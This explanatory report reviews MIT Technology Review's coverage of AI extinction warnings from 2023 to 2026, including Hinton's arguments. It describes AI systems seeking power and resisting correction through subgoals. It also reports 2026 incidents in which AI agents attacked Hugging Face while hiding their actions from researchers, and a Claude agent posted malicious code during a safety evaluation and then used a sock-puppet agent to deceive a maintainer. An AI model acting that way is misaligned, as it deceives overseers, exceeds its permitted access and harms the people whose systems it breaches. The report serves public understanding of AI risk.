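# MIT Technology Review's coverage of AI existential risk in 2023

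## What were the 2023 extinction warnings, and how did MIT Technology Review report them?

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed public warnings that artificial intelligence might end humanity. The idea was decades old, but until then it had been discussed mainly by philosophers, a few small institutes and science-fiction writers. Within months, national leaders were discussing it too. *MIT Technology Review* followed this change closely. Its writers took the warnings seriously as news but often doubted that they were right.

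In this debate, an existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Extinction risk covers only the first of these. The basic argument that AI poses an existential risk starts with companies trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly all mental tasks. Engineers train these systems instead of writing their goals line by line, so a system may end up with goals that differ from the ones its engineers wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system is switched off, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to gather power and resist correction. If it is more capable than the people trying to stop it, they may fail. The standard example is a machine that is asked to make as many paper clips as possible and pursues that goal at the expense of everyone alive. Critics dispute every step of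 this argument. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed the assumptions behind such scenarios, describe the central fear as one of power-seeking intelligences that take over critical infrastructure, or humanity itself.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owns MIT Technology Review, which was founded there in 1899. On its About page, the magazine calls its coverage "independent of any influence, including our ownership by MIT". It has an interest in saying so, but its 2023 coverage gives the claim a little support. Max Tegmark, who organised the first big warning that year, is an MIT professor, and the magazine's writers showed no special warmth towards his cause. On the same page, the magazine describes its readers as people who believe technology can solve hard problems, including business leaders, entrepreneurs, investors and MIT alumni. It also commits its staff, who numbered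 72 around the time of its 120th anniversary, to the belief that technology is "a powerful force for good in humanity". Despite that stated belief, the AI desk's coverage of the AI industry was not cheerful.

Will Douglas Heaven ran that desk as senior editor for AI. Heaven's MIT Technology Review biography lists a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London and an earlier job as chief technology editor at *New Scientist*. Melissa Heikkilä, the desk's other regular writer on these questions, wrote the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, The Algorithm, in 2023. Karen Hao, who had written it earlier, covered "the ethics and social impact of the technology", according to her MIT Technology Review profile, so the newsletter already tended to focus on AI's present effects on people when the extinction debate began. It went out on Mondays and was one of five newsletters that together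 had almost 400,000 subscribers, according to the magazine's entry for the Online Journalism Awards (2023). Editions opened with an informal, first-person essay by Heikkilä and ended with short news items, on which she often gave her opinion. A line from The Algorithm is therefore weaker evidence of the magazine's overall view than a reported feature would be.

The main public events ran as follows.

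| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger model |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter |
| 1 May 2023 | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| Late September 2023 | Six months have passed since the pause letter, without a pause |
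| 1–2 November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit |

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from new technologies. GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

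The organisers also proposed government measures that would take far longer than six months to carry out. These included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

The body of the letter contains neither "extinction" nor "existential risk". It refers to "profound risks to society and humanity" and contains four questions. One is about propaganda, one is about jobs, and only the other two, on nonhuman minds that might replace us and on losing control of civilisation, concern existential risk in the sense above. The footnotes also cite work on both existential and other risks. They list "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, directly above Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on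 machines that escape human control.

AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed that misinformation, effects on work, and safety are all real risks, but argued that the letter described each one wrongly.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was also unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold, but gave no figure. The institute stressed that its request was modest, since products already on the market could stay there, most research could continue, and only a handful of companies could train such models. It suspected that these companies would welcome a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone. As a precedent, it cited recombinant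 DNA research, where scientists halted some experiments and agreed on rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975.

The institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the list passed 1,000 names within days and now has 31,810. Some early names were false because the letter circulated before its planned release and people maliciously added other people's names. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose work the pause would have interrupted, did not sign.

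Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, who left Google that spring to talk freely about AI's dangers, did not either. But Fortune (2023) reported that he thought companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Within days he spoke at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference, where, MIT Sloan reported, he admitted he had no simple solution to push.

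### The statement on extinction

Hinton and the three company heads did sign the next warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May. Its full 22-word text is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It proposes no pause, regulator or deadline. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show those who took these risks seriously how many others did too.

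Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement at its release. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio, Russell, Bill Gates, the California congressman Ted Lieu and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. It also said the center had confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, a sensible precaution after the false names on the pause letter.

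The press release went further than the statement. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only that both should be global priorities. The center also described the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. The signatures can show that eminent people are worried, but not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who put the chance at one in a hundred and someone who put it at one in two could both have signed in good conscience.

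The pause letter asked particular companies to take a specific action by a set time, so its failure was easy to see. The CAIS statement contained no commitment that its signatories could visibly break, which is surely part of why the heads of the leading laboratories could sign it and go on training larger models. But it was much clearer about what its signatories feared. Signing it meant accepting that AI might kill everyone, whereas someone could sign the pause letter out of concern about propaganda or jobs.

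Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the magazine that the wording was deliberate, as Heaven reported in the June essay *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. Hendrycks said he would have used "existential risk" if he had wanted "a Rorschach-test type of statement", because the phrase "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people". Heaven took this to mean that the center did not want anyone to think it was talking about a wrecked economy. Hendrycks added that many of those involved also worried about other risks.

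Because the statement mentions only extinction, it leaves out a future in which people survive but machines hold power permanently, which is an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Reporters did not keep this distinction for long. Roose's first sentence, on the day of release, was about an "existential threat", and Heaven's headline two weeks later used the phrase that Hendrycks had avoided.

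### The magazine takes stock

Heaven's essay set out to explain why so many people had begun to talk this way. Heikkilä (2023) gave a shorter version in the 19 June edition of The Algorithm, which had the same headline as the essay, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. She wrote that it was "a really weird time in AI" and that in six months public talk had gone from chatbots that write sea shanties to systems that could cause human extinction.

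Both writers said in their own voices, and in almost the same words, that fear of AI had followed excitement about it before, but this time felt different because the Overton window had shifted. The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. The claim is hard to fault as a description of the public debate, but it leaves open whether the newly respectable opinion is true. On that question, the writers mostly reported other people's views.

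The coverage gave more space to doubters. Heikkilä quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, and two Meta executives, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, all of whom were dismissive. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are mentioned in two sentences but not quoted. This was partly a matter of access, since Heikkilä had just visited Meta's Paris headquarters to hear about its work. She also told readers what Meta stood to gain, explaining that it had been slower than its rivals to release cutting-edge models and was betting on open-source AI to give it an edge.

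Heaven let Hendrycks explain himself but introduced CAIS as "an agenda-pushing research organization". The description is fair, because the center lists advocacy among its activities. But Heaven also quoted two critics from Data and Society and the AI Now Institute, and described those groups only as studying the social implications of technology. AI Now also campaigns for policy, so a reader would wrongly think that only one side had an agenda.

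### Six months after the letter

By late September no laboratory had paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, since the letter had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears" and voters repeatedly told pollsters they were concerned.

Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, took much the same view of his own letter when Heikkilä interviewed him for the magazine that month. He told her that many researchers and executives had been privately anxious about existential risk but had kept quiet for fear of ridicule. The letter's main aim had been to move the Overton window so that they could speak, and he thought it had succeeded. He was much less happy that the companies were still going ahead at full speed and that the United States had no meaningful regulation. He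 told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom".

Tegmark's September account of the letter's purpose involved some hindsight. In March the Future of Life Institute had described its "central hope" as the companies pausing and using the time to coordinate. It had also already written that the letter could help channel political will, and Tegmark made this the main purpose in September, after it had worked out.

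It is harder to say how much the letter itself raised public concern. ChatGPT was spreading through offices and schools, Hinton had left Google, and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a sentence about extinction, all within about six months. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll that spring in which 61 percent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future, but without an earlier figure for comparison, nobody can tell how much the letter contributed to that. Axios' claim that the letter "helped" seems about right.

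Governments responded with a summit. In June, Heikkilä wrote that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would host a summit on AI regulation in the autumn and hoped to make his country a global home for such rules. She was sceptical because British AI companies would have to follow the European Union's AI Act anyway to sell there. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI models might do catastrophic harm. They agreed to keep talking and to study the risks together, but not to a pause or any binding limit on what the laboratories could train.

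## What did Geoffrey Hinton tell the magazine, and how did it treat his argument?

Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review in unusual detail why he had become afraid of AI. Heaven visited him at home in north London four days before Hinton announced he was leaving Google, and the magazine published the interview on 2 May 2023 as *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech he helped build*. The two spoke again the next day before an audience at EmTech Digital, the magazine's conference at MIT, which Hinton joined by video from home, Courthouse News reported.

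Hinton was a 75-year-old emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who had spent a decade at Google. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. In the 1980s, most AI researchers thought intelligence meant processing symbols such as words and numbers. Hinton worked instead on neural networks, which Heaven writes were then "a joke". A biologist's son, he reasoned that crows solve puzzles without language, so a network should be able to learn complicated things by changing the strength of its connections. One of his graduate students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI and led the development of ChatGPT. Hinton told Heaven he was leaving Google because he wanted to speak freely and was getting too old for detailed technical work. He had no quarrel with the company.

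### Why he stopped thinking the brain learns better

For 40 years Hinton had regarded artificial neural networks as poor imitations of biological ones, but he now thought the artificial networks had overtaken the biological ones. Almost all modern artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which he and two colleagues proposed in the 1980s. The method compares a network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error. The training program then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process over a huge number of examples.

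As evidence, Hinton said that a human brain has 100 trillion connections, while a large language model had perhaps half a trillion and at most a trillion. Yet he estimated that GPT-4 held hundreds of times as much knowledge as any single human. (At EmTech he said a thousand times, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.) He concluded that "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us".

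These figures are rough, since OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4 and there is no unit for what a person knows. But the broad contrast is a correct observation, because the model could answer questions on far more subjects than any one person. The inference that it has a better learning algorithm is less certain, and Hinton was right to qualify it with "maybe". An eighty-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has some 40,000 connections for every second of experience and little need to use them sparingly. A language model typically has more words of training text than connections, so it has to compress what it learns. Backpropagation could be very good at that and still be worse than a brain at learning from little data.

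Heaven raised the usual objection that neural networks need vast amounts of data and energy, while people learn quickly. Hinton replied that "the bottom falls out of that argument" once someone gives a pretrained model a new task, because it can then learn from a handful of examples, which researchers call few-shot learning. Models in 2023 could do this, and the comparison is fairer than it may look because an adult also brings years of learning to a new task. But few-shot learning does not show that the model's earlier training was efficient, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as much language.

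Hinton was also relaxed about the falsehoods that language models produce. He said that people misremember and fill in gaps all the time, and that "these models are doing something just like people". The mistakes are similar, but they can have quite different causes.

His other argument, and I would have said the better one if he had put it first, concerns copying.

Two copies of a model have the same connections, so an engineer can transfer what one has learned to the other by copying the strength of each connection. Hinton imagined 10,000 networks, each with its own experiences, and compared them to 10,000 people who all know something "as soon as one person learns" it. People have to teach each other, and at EmTech he called teaching someone quantum mechanics "a long, painful process". If a model's hardware fails, the same instructions can also run on another machine.

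Hinton was describing existing practice when he said that copies of a model can share what they learn. Engineers already trained large models by running many copies on different batches of data and pooling the adjustments. But his claim that they share it "instantly" goes too far, because the chatbots of 2023 did not learn permanently from their conversations. Information from one conversation reached the other copies only if the company used it in later training.

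Hinton concluded that neural networks are "a new and better form of intelligence". Heaven called this "a huge claim" and noted that some people in the field would laugh at it and others would nod. "New" seems fair, but "better" depends on how much weight one gives to copying and breadth of knowledge, and how much to driving, walking and imagining the future, which Heaven listed as things brains still did better. Hinton also forecast that machines will be "much more intelligent than us in the future". Time estimated in 2023 that models could have as many connections as the brain in less than five years, but Hinton's argument does not depend on that. If GPT-4, with a hundredth of the brain's connections, knew more than any person, the brain's total is not an important threshold.

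### How a more intelligent machine could become dangerous

Hinton argued that intelligent systems could become dangerous through subgoals, the interim steps a system works out for itself to reach its goal. He told Heaven that "get more energy" is a subgoal that almost always helps in biology, so robots might reroute electricity to their own chips, or make more copies of themselves. At EmTech he added control, which he called "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals".

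Power clearly helps with most goals, and in May 2023 there was a little evidence that machines could plan their own steps. Heaven mentioned BabyAGI and AutoGPT, experimental projects that connected chatbots to other programs to string simple tasks together, and called them "tiny steps". But Hinton's suggestion that a machine would pursue power far enough to endanger people was a forecast, and biology supports it less than he implied. Animals seek energy because ancestors that failed to do so left no descendants, and a language model has no such ancestry. It could still work out that more resources would help, but for most of the tasks people set, such as booking a trip, seizing the power grid would take great effort and bring no benefit.

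Later incidents have confirmed part of Hinton's forecast. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton pointed to a July 2026 attack by hundreds of AI agents on the company Hugging Face. The agents were told to exploit a software flaw, and they worked out how to collaborate and hide their actions from human researchers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then created a second agent to pose as a user and persuade the human maintainer to accept it. These agents found deceptive ways to achieve an assigned goal, much as Hinton had feared. They did not try to gain lasting power, so the incidents don't show what a far stronger system would do.

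By then Hinton had also refined his argument. Ma reports that he told the *Atlantic* that a moderately intelligent system told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, but that a really smart one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in. He was less worried about machines misunderstanding us than about machines whose "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". This is a better argument than the paper-clip story, in which the machine can seem too stupid to be dangerous.

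Hinton feared that people with bad aims could do harm even with AI that obeyed them. He named Vladimir Putin and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as people who would want to use AI to win wars or manipulate voters. He said Putin would not hesitate to build robots to kill Ukrainians and would not want to "micromanage them", which would give Putin a reason to let the robots choose their own subgoals. At EmTech, Hinton added that models could learn manipulation from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" and get people to act for them.

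This forecast concerned people as much as machines, and it is the easiest to believe because leaders have long used new technology for war and propaganda. But a war fought with robots or a manipulated election could be terrible without being an existential risk. Hinton moved between the two kinds of danger without saying so, and Heaven did not separate them either.

### LeCun's reply and Heaven's own view

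Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with part of Hinton's argument. "There is no question that machines will become smarter than humans," he told Heaven, adding that the only open questions were when and how. But he expected "a new renaissance for humanity" and rejected the idea that machines would dominate people "simply because they are smarter". He said politics and business show that the most intelligent people are not the most dominating.

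Hinton had not claimed that intelligence brings a lust for power, so LeCun's reply is a good answer to that view but not to Hinton's. In Hinton's account, a machine seeks control because control is useful, even if it has no ambition. LeCun also compared people only with other people, who differ little in intelligence and can gang up on the cleverest. Hinton later made a wider comparison, telling an audience in Toronto that nature has few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones, as Field reports. This is only suggestive, because no animal designed the species that outwitted it. The disagreement is ultimately about whether engineers can build very capable machines that people can still correct, and Heaven's article contains no argument from LeCun that they can.

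Heaven called Yoshua Bengio "more agnostic". Bengio had seen no solid argument ruling out risks as large as those Hinton described, but he warned that "excessive fear can be paralyzing". The lack of such an argument is a reason for precaution, though it does not make disaster likely.

Heaven gave most of his own view at the end. He called the argument "sobering" and shared Hinton's "bleak assessment" of people's ability to act together against serious threats. He also listed inequality, sexism, racism and damage to jobs as real harms that needed attention. But he could not "make the jump from large language models to robot overlords", though he added, "Perhaps I'm an optimist."

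The joke refers to a remark of Hinton's. He had said that if people were asked the odds of a misfortune such as a serious illness in the family, an optimist might say 5 percent and a pessimist might call it certain, while a mildly depressed person would say about 40 percent and usually be right. He counted himself among the mildly depressed. The exchange is charming, but it lets both men treat a disagreement about machines as one about temperament. Heaven's doubt was reasonable in May 2023, but he didn't rebut Hinton's argument or tell readers which step he rejected. He may have thought language models were too far from superintelligence, that machines would not seek power, or that engineers would stop them.

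Heaven also described the danger that worried Hinton as "small". Hinton has since estimated a 10 to 20 percent risk that AI will kill everyone within decades, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that the figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Huang is right that no calculation produces the number, but even a loose estimate of that size would still matter, as Hinton argued. The bus comparison is limited, though, because passengers can refuse to board, and Hinton has doubted since 2023 that humanity would refuse AI.

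### Why he did not expect a pause

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He said at EmTech that it might be rational to stop developing AI, but Brown reports that he thought it naive to expect companies or countries to do so. His reasons were that Google had to compete with Microsoft, the United States had to compete with China, and the technology was too useful in fields such as medicine.

This forecast was accurate, since no laboratory paused. It would be a weaker reason not to ask for a pause, because a failed request can still change what people are willing to discuss.

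Hinton had some hope of cooperation. He said at EmTech that everyone faced the same threat, so "we all ought to be able to cooperate".

 

Hinton told Heaven that the international ban on chemical weapons might be a model because, although it "wasn't foolproof", people on the whole do not use such weapons. The precedent is not encouraging, because AI is worth far more to companies and armies than nerve gas was. Hinton seemed to know this, as he compared the situation to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which an asteroid approaches Earth and nobody can agree on what to do. As Heaven left, Hinton told him to enjoy himself, "because you may not have long".

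### What had changed by December 2025

The magazine interviewed Hinton again for Garrison Lovely's *The AI doomers feel undeterred* (2025), part of its "Hype Correction" series. "Doomer" is an informal, often unfriendly name for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. Lovely noted that many of these people prefer to be called AI safety advocates. Lovely, an outside contributor finishing a book, spoke to 20 people who study or campaign on the subject.

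They were having a difficult year. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users in August, and many people were talking about an investment bubble. Officials in the Trump administration declared the argument over. David Sacks, who led its AI policy, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said it was also wrong to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do whatever people can, was imminent.

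Most of Lovely's interviewees now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, but Lovely found that they, including Bengio, still believed AGI was possible and extremely dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of a cautionary forecast called "AI 2027", said that AI policy "seems to be getting worse" and called the officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that experts had once expected AGI in many decades and now mostly expected it within a few years to 20 years. Even if it were 30 years away, she said, "We should have a lot of people working on this."

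Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". That is true of the argument about subgoals, which doesn't depend on timing. It is less true of Hinton, who became alarmed in 2023 because he now thought machines were "very close" to outdoing us. A real slowdown would therefore have weakened his reason for urgency. But one disappointing product was poor evidence of a slowdown, and later events undercut the officials' verdict. By September 2026, Ma reports, OpenAI and SpaceX were backing Anthropic's calls to slow the development of the most advanced models.

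Lovely let the interviewees speak in their own words and included no critic such as LeCun to answer them, but this doesn't show that the magazine had come to agree with them. Lovely told readers that they might well think AGI was science fiction, and justified the piece by saying that some of these people "have a lot of influence".

The heading above Hinton's interview called him the Nobel laureate "who's not sure what's coming". Hinton said the biggest change of the past few years was that people who were "hard to dismiss" now said AI was dangerous. He named Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The two had recently visited China to explain the danger to the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Hinton thought China's leaders understood it better because many of them were engineers. In 2023 he had not known whether he could get enough powerful people to listen.

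Hinton's most important change of mind came earlier. According to Field, Hinton said in November 2026 that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He had given up that assumption and his belief that superintelligence was far away.

He has also become more specific about what to do. In 2023 he had no simple remedy, but by October 2026 he wanted developers to prove that an advanced model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He still said that AI would not stop. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) nevertheless placed him firmly among those who want to slow it down. The two positions are compatible, since an approval process would delay new models without halting research. Unlike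 a voluntary pause, it would also bind every company in a country at once.

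## How did "How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI" explain the surge, and does the explanation hold?

Heaven attributed the surge to excitement about ChatGPT, the appeal of a frightening story and the interests of some of the people telling it. These factors explain much of why the public began to pay attention in 2023, but much less of why scientists such as Hinton were afraid. They also don't show whether those scientists were right.

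Heaven's essay of 19 June 2023 opens with how many people had signed warnings and how prominent they were, including a former president of Estonia. It then asks whether AI had really become more dangerous and why the people who had ushered it in were now raising the alarm, and it spends most of its length on the second question.

### An old fear with a new audience

Heaven wrote that fear of runaway machines goes back to Alan Turing, and that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil popularised it with talk of a "Singularity", a hypothetical date when machines outstrip people and take over. He took the argument behind the fear from a 2017 paper by Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who signed the CAIS statement. Vold reasons that people might build a machine that can outsmart every other intelligence, they might be unable to control it, and it might do things they do not want.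 Heaven concluded that such a machine could wipe people out.

In this form the argument is weaker than it needs to be. Three things can each be possible without being possible together, and something possible may still be unlikely. The argument needs a reason to expect the three to coincide. Hinton had given the magazine one in early May, when he said that control helps with almost any goal. Heaven repeated Hinton's example of robots that reroute the power grid, then objected that such futures "rest on a string of what-ifs". They do, but Heaven's essay left out Hinton's reason for thinking that one "if" led to the next.

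Heaven covered the range of scenarios better. He explained that a disaster might not require superintelligence, and described a new paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch whose examples range from a chatbot that talks millions of people into dropping out of college to states that build AI superweapons. He also quoted Vold's honest admission that arguments about unprecedented events have to be theoretical. The same is true of arguments about all-out nuclear war, which has never happened either.

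Heaven also argued from history that "AI doom follows AI hype". He pointed to the successes that began with image-recognition records in 2012 and continued with the victories of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, from 2015. That hype soon turned to doomsaying too, he wrote, as Stephen Hawking, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Elon Musk raised the alarm. But Hawking and Musk gave their best-known warnings in late 2014, before AlphaGo had beaten any champion. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk had publicly recommended, came out a few months before those warnings and may have done as much as the hype to prompt them.

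Heaven pointed out that those celebrities were not AI experts, whereas by 2023 many of the worried people were. Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google's AI lab, laughed off such worries in 2015, saying he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but he told Heaven he was keeping an open mind and that fast progress had "led scientists to rethink the risks". Ng's remark about fast progress is the essay's most direct answer to why the builders were afraid, but Heaven did not pursue it.

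He gave more attention to the public. ChatGPT had shown everyone what AI could do, and François Chollet, a researcher at Google, thought people took one sudden jump in ability as a sign of more to come. Meredith Whittaker of Signal thought that talking to a chatbot made it seem human, which led people to credit it with other powers. She also said that "ghost stories are contagious" because being afraid is exciting. Heikkilä agreed, writing in that day's edition of the newsletter The Algorithm that Whittaker "sums it up nicely".

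### Who gains, and who gets to speak

The essay's last explanation is self-interest. Jenna Burrell of Data and Society suspected that the threat of real regulation had pushed people to take a position, since a catastrophe that has not happened yet can keep regulators busy without anyone losing business. Chollet told Heaven that the top AI firms need people to believe they are building AGI, and that fear makes a product seem powerful.

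These motives could fit Sam Altman, but not Hinton, who had just left Google, or professors such as Bengio and Russell. Heaven also looked for motives only among those warning of existential risk. LeCun, who called the doomerism "preposterously ridiculous", worked for Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who called it "an absurd use of our time", ran the AI company Cohere. Strict safety rules could have cost both firms money.

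Heaven quoted two people who had signed the CAIS statement, Hendrycks and Vold. He quoted six on the other side: LeCun, Gomez, Whittaker, Burrell, Chollet and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. Ng falls in between. Heaven gave the six well over twice as many quoted words as the two, and gave Whittaker alone more than Hendrycks and Vold together. The imbalance is even greater than these counts suggest, because Vold's quotation is a concession and most of Hendrycks's is about wording. A worried researcher describes a danger in only one quoted sentence. However, Heaven did summarise the worried side's arguments himself, at some length, and only LeCun, Gomez and Whittaker dismissed the risk outright. The other three questioned motives, or what the warnings would do to policy.

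### Why people believe it, and whether it is true

Heaven's explanations are that people enjoy frightening stories, chatbots seem human, and companies like to look powerful. These could all be correct whether advanced AI is harmless or deadly, so they aren't evidence about how dangerous it is. Similarly, smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but that isn't evidence about how often houses burn.

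Motives matter when the only evidence is someone's word. Most readers in 2023 could not judge the technical argument and had to rely on the names under the warnings, so they had good reason to discount the signatures of people who stood to gain. That reason does not extend to Vold's or Hinton's arguments, which anyone can examine without trusting either of them.

Heaven never wrote that explaining the fear refutes it. Near the start he asked whether AI had really become more dangerous, but he did not answer the question. His wording, though, suggests that people picked up the belief from one another instead of reasoning their way to it. A meme is an idea that spreads by imitation, and he headed one part of the essay "The doom contagion".

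Whittaker also addressed the danger itself. She told Heaven that there was no more evidence for existential risk than there had been in 1950, and that belief in it was closer to religious fervour than to science. Heaven printed the remark without a reply. Her claim about the evidence was an exaggeration even then. In 1950 no machine could hold a conversation or write a working program. By 2023 machines did both, which is relevant to whether people might one day build one that outsmarts them.

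### The hype falls and the fear comes back

If talk of doom follows hype, it should fade when the hype does. The magazine set up a test of this in December 2025 with "Hype Correction", a series meant to reset expectations of AI. According to the magazine's own description, reproduced in Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*, the series included articles on Altman's promises, a possible investment bubble, AI coding tools and whether chatbots could replace lawyers.

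In his lead essay, *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025), Heaven argued that the heads of the AI companies had made promises they could not keep, that businesses were slow to adopt the technology, and that GPT-5 had felt like "more of the same". He added that large language models are not the whole of AI, that AI is not a quick fix, that the boom might be a bubble, and that ChatGPT was one step in a much longer history.

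Heaven handled the evidence carefully. A well-known MIT study had found that 95 percent of businesses got no value from AI. Heaven explained that this figure covered custom-built systems still in the pilot stage after six months. He added that workers at about 90 percent of the companies surveyed were using personal chatbot accounts, whose value nobody had measured. He also warned readers against "anti-hype", because progress in technology has always come in fits and starts.

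This essay does not mention extinction, but Heaven wrote in it that it had "become obvious" that language models were not the doorway to AGI, which would put the danger further off. That was not obvious, because he relied on Ilya Sutskever's statement that the models generalise far worse than people do, which describes a weakness but does not prove a limit. Nine months later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" over the past year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research, and Heaven's claim about language models has aged much worse than his warning about anti-hype.

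Specialists stayed worried after the hype cooled. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, found them more panicked in August 2025, the month of the GPT-5 launch, and the people Lovely interviewed for "Hype Correction" were still worried in December. The public, however, lost interest. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, observed in March that people had moved on from the warnings of a few years earlier to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. So Heaven's rule describes public attention fairly well but specialists' beliefs poorly.

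The lull ended on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

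Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, counted 159 million views for Coxon's post and 41 million for Hubinger's. The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face and that, within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and governments to "pace" the most advanced AI.

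In a sense this wave of fear did follow hype, since Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that Axios thought could reach $2 trillion. But there has been some kind of hype about AI ever since ChatGPT, so the rule that doom follows hype would have fitted a wave of fear in almost any month and doesn't explain why this one came when it did.

Hubinger's case is more informative, because he had been saying the same thing for years. Newton quotes a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that a model that thought it could kill people would do so. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed. By 2026 his message had not changed, but the models were far stronger and had begun to break into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Claude models had compromised at least three organisations during tests.

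Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, gave the Hugging Face attack as one likely reason Coxon's warning spread so far. Coxon named no single breakthrough. In a TIME interview, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that things were speeding up and were "not under control". More reports followed, and on 17 September PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) covered six new cases of worrying behaviour that OpenAI had found in its models.

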